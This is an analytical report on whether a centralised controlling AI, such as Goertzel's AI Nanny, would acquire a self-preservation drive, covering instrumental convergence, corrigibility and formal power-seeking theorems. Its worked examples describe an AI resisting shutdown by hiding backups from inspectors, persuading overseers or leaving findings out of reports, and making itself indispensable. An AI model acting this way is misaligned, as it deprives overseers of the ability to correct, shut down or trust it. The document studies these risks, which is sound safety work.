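# Self-preservation in a centralised controlling agent, and the choice between central control and decentralisation

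## The question and the terms it needs

Some writers on the long-term future propose that a single powerful agent, most likely an artificial intelligence (AI), should govern the world or at least control its most dangerous technologies. Many independent powers may be unable to stop arms races or keep destructive weapons from reckless actors, and one agent with authority over all of them might manage both. But that agent might come to protect its own existence, and then nobody could correct it or switch it off. People use terms such as "singleton", "goal" and "self-preservation" in several senses, so assessing the proposal requires care with words.

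### From singleton to controller

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

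Very different arrangements could qualify as singletons, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more intelligent than any person), provided that nothing else could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a case with no ruler in the ordinary sense, where a self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and holdouts gain by joining. A singleton could contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. All the versions can solve coordination problems on a global scale, and Bostrom weighs this benefit against the risk that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation.

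A controller is a singleton, or something close to one, in which one artificial agent makes the top decisions. Bostrom first used "singleton" for a kind of order, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses it in nearly this sense, describing a "superintelligent singleton" as an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can therefore set global policy alone. The change matters because an order is much harder to separate from a controller than from an elected government. Voters in a world republic can replace their government without threatening the singleton, because the republic continues. Under a controller, the agent that reformers would have to change or remove also holds whatever means protect the order against rebellion.

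The words "or something close to one" also matter, because a controlling machine may not be the highest agency. If a human assembly could overrule the machine whenever it chose, the assembly would be the highest agency and the machine its instrument. Likewise, a machine that people can reliably switch off may be part of a singleton, but it is not the singleton's highest agency.

The alternative is a decentralised system, in which there are several independent powers, human or artificial, and none can overrule all the others. Relations between states today are an example. Local variety alone does not make a system decentralised, so a world republic with a hundred self-governing provinces is still centralised if its central government can overrule any of them. Two superpowers form a decentralised system as long as neither can command the other.

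### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gave the idea of a controller a concrete form. His "AI Nanny" would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the futurists' name for a period of runaway change driven by machines more intelligent than people. The machine would be mildly superhuman, which Goertzel glosses, a little surprisingly, as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems across the world, online and physical, and it would command a very large force of robots, with links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would hold an explicit set of goals and choose the actions that it calculated would serve them best. Its programmers would give it:

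- a strong inhibition against changing those goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic resources;
- a mandate to block any technology that would endanger its other work;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
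- a mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel offers this as a rough sketch of a class of systems, and some of its provisions conflict over shutdown. The mandate to block dangerous technologies directs the machine to defend itself against one class of threats, and a new device for disabling it would plausibly fall into that class. The 200-year limit requires the machine to give up power, but to another AI, and nothing on the list lets people switch the machine off before the term ends. Goertzel imagines someone spotting a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody can undo the mistake, and his entire answer is "Oops."

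His case for building the machine rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off the most dangerous events.
4. An AI Nanny is a considerably easier technical problem than a technology that would, with high probability, launch a full positive Singularity.
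5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel presents the first four premises as empirical claims, likely but uncertain, and the fifth as a value judgement. He concludes that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the fourth premise. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they believe a safe AI Nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of programming a "Friendly" AI, a more ambitious kind of system whose difficulties Goertzel hoped to postpone. If they are right, his stopgap would be nearly as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

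The fifth premise makes the AI Nanny temporary. A machine that kept power after its 200 years would impose the lasting constraint that Goertzel rejects, so a disposition to preserve itself would undercut the argument for building it. However, the abstract of his 2012 journal article on the same idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a machine that either delays the Singularity or forestalls it for ever.

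### Goals, shutdown and correction

The AI Nanny is a clear example of a goal-directed agent, a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to bring about certain outcomes. A chess program does this within the game by comparing the positions its moves could lead to, whereas a thermostat simply turns on the heating when the temperature falls. The word "goal" here describes how a system selects its actions and doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) divide agency into autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals and generality, and a system may have much of one and little of another.

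A final goal is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps achieve something else. For the AI Nanny, ending disease would be a final goal and maintaining a steady electricity supply an instrumental one. Survival can be either. Bostrom observes that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, whereas designers could build an artificial agent that did not value its survival this way but still had instrumental reasons to survive. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, including staying in operation.

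Shutdown means ending an agent's operation, or disabling it so that it can no longer act on its goals. For most machines this is a matter of good engineering, since a machine such as a circular saw cannot act to prevent its own shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an AI system, however, may be able to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

Correction is the broader term, covering any change to an agent's goals or behaviour after somebody has noticed a fault, as well as the agent's removal from power. An agent is corrigible if it is disposed to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. The entitlement condition is necessary because an agent that let anyone reprogram it would be no safer than one that let nobody do so.

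Corrigibility is mainly insurance against misalignment. An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from those that its makers, or the people it affects, would want it to have. These two groups may disagree, and the disagreement could be serious if the machine governs everyone. Uuk and colleagues define alignment relative to a party, so the same controller might be aligned with the company that built it but misaligned with most of the world. They also consider active resistance to correction worse in kind than unpredictability, because it is much harder to recover from.

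### Capacity, incentive and drive

Discussions of self-preservation often run together an agent's capacity to protect itself, its incentive to do so, and a drive to do so.

Capacity is what the agent could do if it tried. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its own existence. He draws no conclusion about whether it would use that power against people who wanted to change it. He warns against assuming that every singleton would share the vices he attributes to large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers.

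Incentive concerns what would serve the agent's goals. Let *U* measure how well an outcome meets those goals, and let E stand for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The agent has an incentive to resist a shutdown order when

E[*U* | resist] > E[*U* | comply].

This condition is stricter than doing better when switched on than when switched off, because resisting shutdown sets back the agent's own goals to some extent and may fail. In an invented example, an AI Nanny expects to achieve 100 units of its goals if it runs undisturbed, 90 if it accepts shutdown and a competent successor takes over, and 85 if it fights the order and wrecks part of its own infrastructure. It would do best if the order never came, but once ordered to shut down, it does better to comply. If it expected only 20 units under the successor, it would have an incentive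 to resist, even though its goals and powers were the same.

A self-preservation drive is a stable disposition to prevent one's own shutdown, replacement or disabling, whether as a means or for its own sake. It describes how an agent behaves across many situations, and is distinct from both the capacity and the incentive to preserve itself. A chess program that would win more games by running longer has an incentive of a sort but no capacity to act on it. An official at the end of a term may have the means to stay in power and much to gain by it, and still leave on the appointed day. An agent can also have the drive when its intended goal gives it no reason to keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose user's final aim is that it should shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful, so the agent gets some reward for taking them. If it confuses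 this reward with the real aim, it has in effect acquired a different goal, and may stay on indefinitely to collect more reward.

Past use of the word "drive" invites confusion. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used it for tendencies, including self-protection, that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. This usage goes straight from a reason for acting to a tendency to act. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological tug. He notes that nobody would say the average person has a drive to fill out tax returns, although doing so serves most people's goals. Using "incentive" for the reason and "drive" for the disposition answers much of his objection. The distinction is also consistent with the view of Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who accept that continued operation could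 become instrumentally valuable to a system but deny that every capable AI must therefore resist intervention.

Experimental researchers use a related pair of terms, capability and propensity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, and its propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment. In this report, capacity is capability together with the access needed to use it, and a drive is a strong and stable propensity. Neither term matches incentive exactly, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes close by including under propensities why systems use the abilities that undermine control, as well as how often. Uuk and colleagues list self-preservation among the properties they call capability-focused but define it as an attempt to resist shutdown,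 which is a propensity. They acknowledge that capabilities and propensities are sometimes difficult to separate.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in current AI models, describes loss of control as a state in which people cannot reliably adjust a system's behaviour by oversight, intervention, correction or shutdown. It holds that this requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third condition, an enabling environment, in which the system has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. Any of these conditions may be missing for an ordinary commercial AI system. A controller, however, needs the environment and much of the capability to do its job, so its builders would supply them on purpose, leaving only the propensity to chance or good design.

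The first question is whether a self-preservation drive would arise in a controller, an agent with ample means of protecting itself and no rivals to fear. The second is how such a drive would affect the comparison between a controller and a decentralised system. A controller with good goals and a strong drive would fend off both usurpers and reformers, and the people under it might lose little as long as its goals stayed good. If the controller were misaligned, the same drive could prevent anyone from correcting the error and so make it permanent. A self-protecting agent in a decentralised system can also do great harm, but it faces other powers that it does not control. Those powers bring back the arms races and the scattered means of destruction that a controller was supposed to end.

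## Why having a goal gives a reason to stay switched on

The usual argument for expecting a self-preservation drive in a controller is that a goal-directed agent chooses actions by their expected results, and an agent that has stopped running can bring about no further results. This argument does not assume fear or ambition. Omohundro (2008) opened the published version of *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do these things.

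Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it will play no good chess once it is off. Stuart Russell makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it is dead. Bostrom is more guarded. He argues that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent could make success more likely by still being around, which gives it an instrumental reason to try to survive. He claims only that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree", and "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

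### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent has a goal that reaches into the future, so later events affect how well it does.
2. The agent's continued operation would serve that goal better than whatever would follow its shutdown.
3. The agent foresees that somebody may shut it down.
4. It has some means of preventing this.
5. Nothing else that it values outweighs preventing it.

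If all five hold, the agent has an incentive to prevent its shutdown. A goal-directed agent acts on the incentives it recognises, so it will try to do so. If all five hold in most situations the agent meets, its resistance will be stable enough to count as a drive.

Nothing on the list concerns emotion or evolutionary origin. Omohundro thinks the argument covers anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria, and he complains that critics have called it anthropomorphic or said it applies only to evolved or emotional systems. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, regardless of whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. A critic can still deny that a useful machine needs a goal in this sense. The philosopher Gallow (*Instrumental Convergence?*) asks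 why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most technology does now. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. The concern has less force against a controller like Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would have explicit goals by design.

A chess program has a goal but can't foresee being shut down, because its model of the world contains only the chessboard. More capable agents tend to have both the foresight to anticipate shutdown and the means to resist it. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The shutdown problem*, mentions agents that disable their off-switches, make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers or block access to their power source. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*,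 expects systems to harden their hardware, store their data redundantly and spread it over several locations. These measures are also ordinary good engineering. Operators of important computer networks already use them, and the builders of a controller that had to survive sabotage would install them before switching it on.

The chess robot makes the argument look simpler than it is because it values only one thing. Omohundro points out that its utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, gives no negative weight to murder. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him. An agent that values other things has to weigh survival against them. Gallow complains that discussions of instrumental convergence often skip this step and move from the claim that something would be valuable to have to the claim that it would be rational to pursue.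 He observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Likewise, survival may be useful to an agent that doesn't have sufficient reason to fight for it.

### When resistance pays

A short calculation shows how the drawbacks of resisting shutdown affect the agent's reason to resist. Let *p* be the probability that someone will shut the agent down if it does nothing. Let V_on be the value the agent assigns to the future if it keeps running, and V_off the value it assigns if it does not. Let *k* be the value it must give up to resist successfully, in the same units.

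An agent that resists gets V_on − *k*. An agent that does nothing gets V_on with probability 1 − *p* and V_off with probability *p*, which averages out at V_on − *p*(V_on − V_off). Resisting is therefore better when

*p*(V_on − V_off) > *k*.

The left-hand side is the gain from removing the risk of shutdown. The table gives this gain for three possible outcomes after a shutdown, assuming V_on is 100. For each outcome, it shows the gain when the agent sees a one-in-ten chance of shutdown and when the agent has already received the order to shut down.

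| What follows the shutdown | V_off | Gain if *p* = 0.1 | Gain if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pursues the goal | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| A fair replacement takes over | 60 | 4 | 40 |
| A successor with the same goals takes over | 98 | 0.2 | 2 |

If resisting loses the agent 3 units, an agent facing a one-in-ten risk will resist in the first two cases and do nothing in the third. The cases differ only in the agent's forecast of what happens after it stops, since its capacity, intelligence and final goal are the same in all three. The earlier example of an AI Nanny that has received a shutdown order fits the same formula with *p* = 1. Fighting lost it 15 units and could gain it only 10.

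The figures in the table assume that resistance always succeeds. If it only reduces the chance of shutdown from *p* to a smaller probability *q*, the gain is (*p* − *q*)(V_on − V_off), so a measure that halves the risk is worth half as much as the table shows. A failed attempt might also alarm the overseers and lead them to choose a successor less favourable to the agent's goal, which lowers the expected value of resisting.

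How much the agent must give up to stay switched on also depends on the method. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats the human power to override an agent as something that continually reduces the agent's prospects, and argues that the agent will compare what each way of limiting this loss would require. It might remove the people who hold the power, influence them, or make itself so useful that they never use it. It might also find that complying requires the least. The relevant *k* is what the agent gives up under the least demanding method that works. For a machine that runs a planet's hospitals and power stations, becoming indispensable might take almost no extra effort, because it would happen through the machine's normal work.

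How much an agent loses by resisting shutdown also changes over time. Suppose that a fair replacement would follow the shutdown, as in the second row of the table, and that defying a shutdown order would lose the agent 50 units because guards stand by the machines. Defiance would gain it only 40, so it complies when the order comes. A year earlier, when the chance of such an order was one in ten, it could have made a hidden backup by giving up 1 unit, for an expected gain of 4. It therefore had sufficient reason to make the backup but not to disobey the order. An inspector who tested the agent only by giving the order would have seen it comply and might have missed the backup.

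### Goals that seem to need no survivor

The argument clearly does not apply to some goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Omohundro calls this goal perverse and considers such goals irrelevant to most real systems. It is harder to judge whether the argument applies to goals with an end point, goals that others can pursue, and goals that include obedience.

If an agent's only goal is to deliver a report by Friday and someone threatens to switch it off on Wednesday, the premises hold and it has a reason to resist. By Saturday it has delivered the report, so V_on and V_off are equal and it no longer has that reason. Gallow gives a similar case of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pausing to improve its own intelligence or hoard resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The example is evidence against several of the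 instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, but the agent still has a reason to survive until it delivers the milk.

Whether the reason disappears completely on Saturday depends on how the builders specified the goal. An agent that tries to make successful delivery as probable as possible can always check again. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that the right report arrived, and further checking would make it 99.95 per cent sure, then V_on is 99.95 and V_off is 99.9. Resisting shutdown would therefore gain it at most 0.05 units, and almost any real downside of resisting would outweigh that. So a deadline weakens the incentive a great deal but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero. A controller's main work has no deadline in any case. It would have to prevent arms races and block dangerous technologies for as long as people can build weapons, and Goertzel's 200-year limit is too distant to help much.

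Other goals need an agent to pursue them, but not a particular one. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case where two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the goals to the other. Here V_off is greater than V_on, so the left-hand side of the condition is negative and the agent has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving a particular machine or program need not be an important instrumental goal for them. Continuity of the goal may matter more. Omohundro agrees that losing one copy among many is less of a catastrophe, but adds that a copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. That doubt about others' commitment is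 one reason the table gives the same-goal successor 98 instead of 100.

An agent that cares about its goal and little about its hardware will accept a replacement that shares the goal, but it will oppose any change to the goal even if it can go on running. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. People who want to correct a controller generally want its successor to have different goals, so the controller's incentive to resist is strongest when people have most reason to intervene. If the controller is aligned and the engineers want to move it to newer machines, V_off might be 98, and at a one-in-ten risk the gain from resistance is 0.2. If the controller is misaligned and its successor would dismantle everything it has built, the controller might value that outcome at V_off = −50, and the gain at the same risk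 is 15.

Omohundro allows that a system may agree to change its goals to avoid something worse. A system facing destruction would prefer a change that keeps part of its original goal, much as an offender might accept rehabilitation to stay out of prison. This depends on a credible threat. People who can switch an agent off can use that power to get it to accept a correction, but a controller that has secured itself against shutdown has no such reason to agree.

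Making the agent obedient seems the most direct remedy, but its effect depends on how the builders write obedience into the goal. An agent that aims to carry out as many orders as possible has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't carry out orders once it is off. A heavy penalty for disobeying an order it has received works better. With a penalty of 200 units, even an agent that expects nothing of value after its shutdown will comply, since defiance could gain it only 100. But the penalty applies only after an order is given, so the agent could still try to prevent the order by persuading the overseers that all is well or leaving an awkward finding out of a report. If it faces a one-in-ten risk of shutdown and expects nothing of value afterwards, such steps would gain it 10 units, with a possible loss of 1. Its builders would have to give it a separate reason not to interfere with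 the overseers' decision.

### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an early step in the informal argument is mistaken. As he reconstructs the argument, self-preservation would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation and therefore likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that a realistic agent may have many final goals, and that what serves one of them may not serve the whole set. The set might include respect for human preferences and well-being, which could conflict with self-preservation. He concludes that we need assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight each one carries before we can infer that it will try to preserve itself.

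An example supports his claim. Suppose an agent runs a global health programme, also cares about people's wishes, and receives an order to shut down. For the health programme alone, continuing is worth 40 units more than stopping. By defying the order, the agent would lose 60 units of what it values in respecting people's wishes, so it complies. If it gave those wishes half the weight, it would lose only 30 units and would resist. Survival serves the health programme in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't predict whether the agent will resist.

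The best reply is to concede this and restate the argument for the agent's whole set of goals. In his March 2008 talk at AGI-08, Omohundro considered a robot that wants to play both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. He used the economists' idea of a utility function, which puts all of an agent's goals on a single scale. An agent with no consistent scale can lose resources for nothing. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles and never improve its position by its own standards. Once an agent has one scale, V_on and V_off measure how well its goals fare as a whole, and the resistance condition applies unchanged. Clark acknowledges that this reply is limited because it assumes the agent can compare all outcomes. His argument doesn't cover agents that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and some designers propose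 to build such agents deliberately.

On this reading, benevolent goals help only if they give the controller more to lose by resisting or make shutdown more attractive. Concern for human welfare need not help, because a controller that cares about welfare and believes it governs well will expect people to be worse off after its removal. Its concern therefore raises V_on − V_off as well as what it stands to lose by resisting violently. Clark argues that a correctly specified welfare goal rules out destroying humanity but still allows the machine to quietly ensure that people never use their power to override it. If the goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, it also gives very little weight to harm done to the overseers. A hundred overseers among eight billion people account for about one part in 80 million of the total, so a small expected improvement for everyone else could outweigh a serious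 wrong done to all hundred.

Clark's result holds only under stated conditions, the most important being that the agent treats its goal, and its competence in pursuing it, as settled. Such an agent learns nothing from an order to stop. Suppose instead that an agent regards its overseers as a source of information, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an order to shut down means it has made a grave mistake, in which case continuing would be worth −100 instead of 100. The expected value of continuing after the order is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so if a replacement would achieve 60, the agent should prefer to stop. This removes much of the danger, but it depends on the agent's willingness to doubt itself, and Clark admits that researchers dispute how common the settled kind of agent is.

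Thorstad also defends obedience with an example about his dog. On a walk, the dog picks up something it would prefer to eat, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The natural explanation is that the dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but its preference given the request is to drop it. An agent might similarly prefer running to stopping but still prefer to stop when asked. Such preferences would lead the agent to obey the order, but without some further restriction they would not keep it from acting beforehand to prevent the order. A dog with the same preferences might learn to pick things up when its owner is looking away. Thorstad's statement of the problem includes both requirements separately, asking for agents that shut down on request and that do not try to prevent the request.

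Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent might resist shutdown in many situations and still stop when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because such a catastrophe would wreck most of the goals it could have. This is a reasonable response to fears of human extinction, but it is weaker against fears of a controller that governs badly, for two reasons. First, the definition of existential catastrophe that Thorstad borrows from Bostrom includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which a population could suffer while remaining alive and well fed. Second, the agent has to recognise the outcome as bad, and a misaligned controller that has locked the world into its preferred arrangement will consider that a success.

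Thorstad is right that the argument gives no estimate of how many agents would meet the condition. Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that if we drew an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, we should think it no more likely than not to choose what promotes its survival. Clark answers that an early shutdown makes an agent less successful at any particular goal that needs a span of continued operation, however goals in general are distributed. He grants that knowing the direction of the effect without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction". For a controller, the size depends on its designers' choices about its goals, its successor and how much it would lose by interfering with its overseers.

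### Drives that begin in training

An agent can also acquire the drive without calculating that survival would serve its goals, because training may turn survival from a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains how this kind of error arises in a common training method. Developers who can't write down what they want show people pairs of behaviours and ask which they prefer. They then use the answers to fit a reward function, a scoring rule for the agent to maximise. But people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later as well as what they value now. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The usual method doesn't distinguish between the two, so the reward function can treat a means as an end.

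A small error of this kind can have severe effects. The paper describes an agent that moves between an ordinary state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a final state with a large reward. The agent can reach the final state only through the intermediate one, and must then spend a long time in the ordinary state before it can try again. If the final reward is 20 and a full circuit takes about a hundred steps, an agent that does what its makers want averages about 0.2 a step. If the learned scoring rule mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, an agent that stays in that state scores 1 a step by the faulty rule, about five times what it would score by completing circuits. Its true reward is −1 a step, the worst result available.

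Continued operation is an intermediate state to which this could happen. People who compare records of an agent's work will tend to prefer those in which it kept its power supply and finished the job to those in which it broke down. A scoring rule fitted to their choices might then give some credit for staying on for its own sake. Staying on, like waiting in the intermediate state, is also easier to keep doing than completing a difficult task. This is an extrapolation from the mechanism, and the strength of any such effect would depend on the training data.

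A drive of this sort would persist under measures that weaken an instrumental one. Suppose training leads an agent to place 30 units of value on its own continued operation, in addition to the 100 it expects to achieve for its other goals. A successor with the same other goals would still achieve 98 for them. At a one-in-ten risk of shutdown, the gain from resistance rises from 0.2 to 3.2. The agent would also have a reason to keep running after its work was done, so a deadline would no longer help. Humans have this kind of drive because evolution favoured creatures that avoided death, and many people would refuse to die even if somebody else could carry on all their projects.

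The drive might also come from imitation. Developers train language models to predict text, nearly all of it written by people, and that text includes many characters who plead for their lives and many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off. A model that has learned to continue such passages might protect itself when its situation resembles one of them, even if it has no goal that its survival would serve. Bostrom discusses a more direct kind of inheritance, in which engineers copy a particular human brain into software and the copy keeps that person's motives. He urges caution even there, because the copying or later enhancement could corrupt the motives. A language model is less closely tied to its sources, which also include captains who go down with their ships and officials who resign when asked.

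These origins would lead to different behaviour. An agent that protects itself for instrumental reasons should become more compliant when it learns that its successor shares its goals, and more resistant as the successor's goals diverge from its own. An agent that values its survival for its own sake should resist even when the successor shares its goals. If the agent is imitating, the wording of the situation should matter most, so a model that resisted a dramatic threat of deletion might accept the same event described as routine maintenance. A controller could have more than one of these dispositions, and a remedy for one might leave the others intact. For example, an assurance about its successor's goals would do little to reduce resistance in an agent that valued its own operation as an end.

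## What the theorems about shutdown and power prove

The informal argument does not show how many possible agents would have sufficient reason to resist shutdown. Some researchers have tried to work out what share of an agent's possible goals would lead it to stay switched on. Elliott Thornley instead considered a single agent and asked which features of its preferences would make it interfere with its off-button. In replies from June 2026, Thorstad questions whether the proofs' assumptions fit any agent that people are likely to build, but does not challenge the proofs themselves.

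### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether the expectation that intelligent machines will seek power has a mathematical basis or comes from imagining them as people. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects on each step it spends there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its full value and one two steps away for 81 per cent. An agent behaves optimally if it collects the largest discounted total available.

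In the main example, an agent starts at a junction, where it can go left into one room, go right into another or shut down. It can never return to the junction. The left room has two places, A and B. The agent can stay at A indefinitely, but after visiting B it must go straight back to A. The right room has places C and D, and the agent can stay at either or move between them. If the agent shuts down, it stays shut down for ever and keeps receiving the reward for that state, which represents how good a future without the agent is by the agent's own standard.

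Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take many reward functions, work out the best the agent could do from a given state under each one, and average the results. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent that has shut down has no choices left, so its reward averages 1/2 a step. An agent in the right room can settle at whichever of C and D has the higher reward, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. The average for the left room is between these two, because the agent can collect B's reward only on every other step.

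The formula for the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward of state *s*, V\*(*s*, γ) is the best discounted total the agent can get starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. The formula gives 1/2 for shutdown, 2/3 for the right room and (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) for place A in the left room, which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

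An agent sometimes does better by moving to the state with less power. In another example, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move is still better with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour under most reward functions.

### Shuffling the rewards

These averages depend on which reward functions are averaged. For example, if only the shutdown state carried a reward, it would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that holds whatever reward function one starts with. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

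The two rooms are small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters. The junction and the entrances to the rooms then make no difference, because the agent passes through them once. That leaves five places, and the rewards to distribute among them might be 8, 7, 4, 2 and 1. There are 120 ways to do it:

| Best choice | Number of arrangements |
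|---|---|
| Go right | 60 |
| Go left | 30 |
| Shut down | 30 |

Shutting down is best in the 24 arrangements that put the 8 on the shutdown state. It is also best in the six that put the 7 on the shutdown state and the 8 on B, where the agent can collect it only half the time. In the other 90 arrangements, three-quarters of the total, the agent does better by staying on.

The general proof works by pairing arrangements. Take any arrangement in which going left is better than going right, then swap the rewards of A and C and the rewards of B and D. Going right is now better, because the right room allows everything that the left room allowed and also lets the agent wait in the second place. Each arrangement that favours the left has its own partner that favours the right, so the left can never win the count. More generally, suppose that the futures open to the agent after action *a* include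 a relabelled copy of those open to it after action *b*. Under some conditions on how the two sets of futures connect, every reward function R then satisfies

number of shuffles of R that favour *a* ≥ number of shuffles of R that favour *b*.

This is the sense of "most" in the claim that most reward functions favour keeping options open. The comparison between the rooms holds at every discount rate, but the shutdown result assumes an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, so it does not automatically apply to one that discounts future reward.

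Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened these results. For the two-room example, they raised the guaranteed share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters, the share in the table. They also extended the theory to agents that do not choose optimally, provided that a change of goal can redirect their choices. Larger environments can give much more lopsided counts. In Pac-Man, one move may end the game while the others leave thousands of futures open, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

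The original paper cautions that agents in real tasks usually see only part of the state of the world, and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. It states that its results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Clark notes that Turner has also warned elsewhere that trained systems do not necessarily pursue the reward their developers used to train them, so a theorem about the best way to collect reward may not describe them.

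### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests the counting method by replacing the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and exactly one place in the model carries a reward. Then 100 of the 104 possible positions for the reward are in Dreamland, compared with the one in five that favoured shutdown in the original example.

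Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the count does predict behaviour, builders can make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sessions of counting sheep and would value them all alike. But then the number of states in Dreamland is irrelevant, and it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is a single state.

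The natural reply is the better one, and it weakens every numerical result of this kind, because figures such as three-quarters or one in a million depend on how finely the modeller has divided the world into states. It does less to weaken the idea behind the figures, which is that a running agent can choose among futures it may value very differently, and shutting it down removes that choice.

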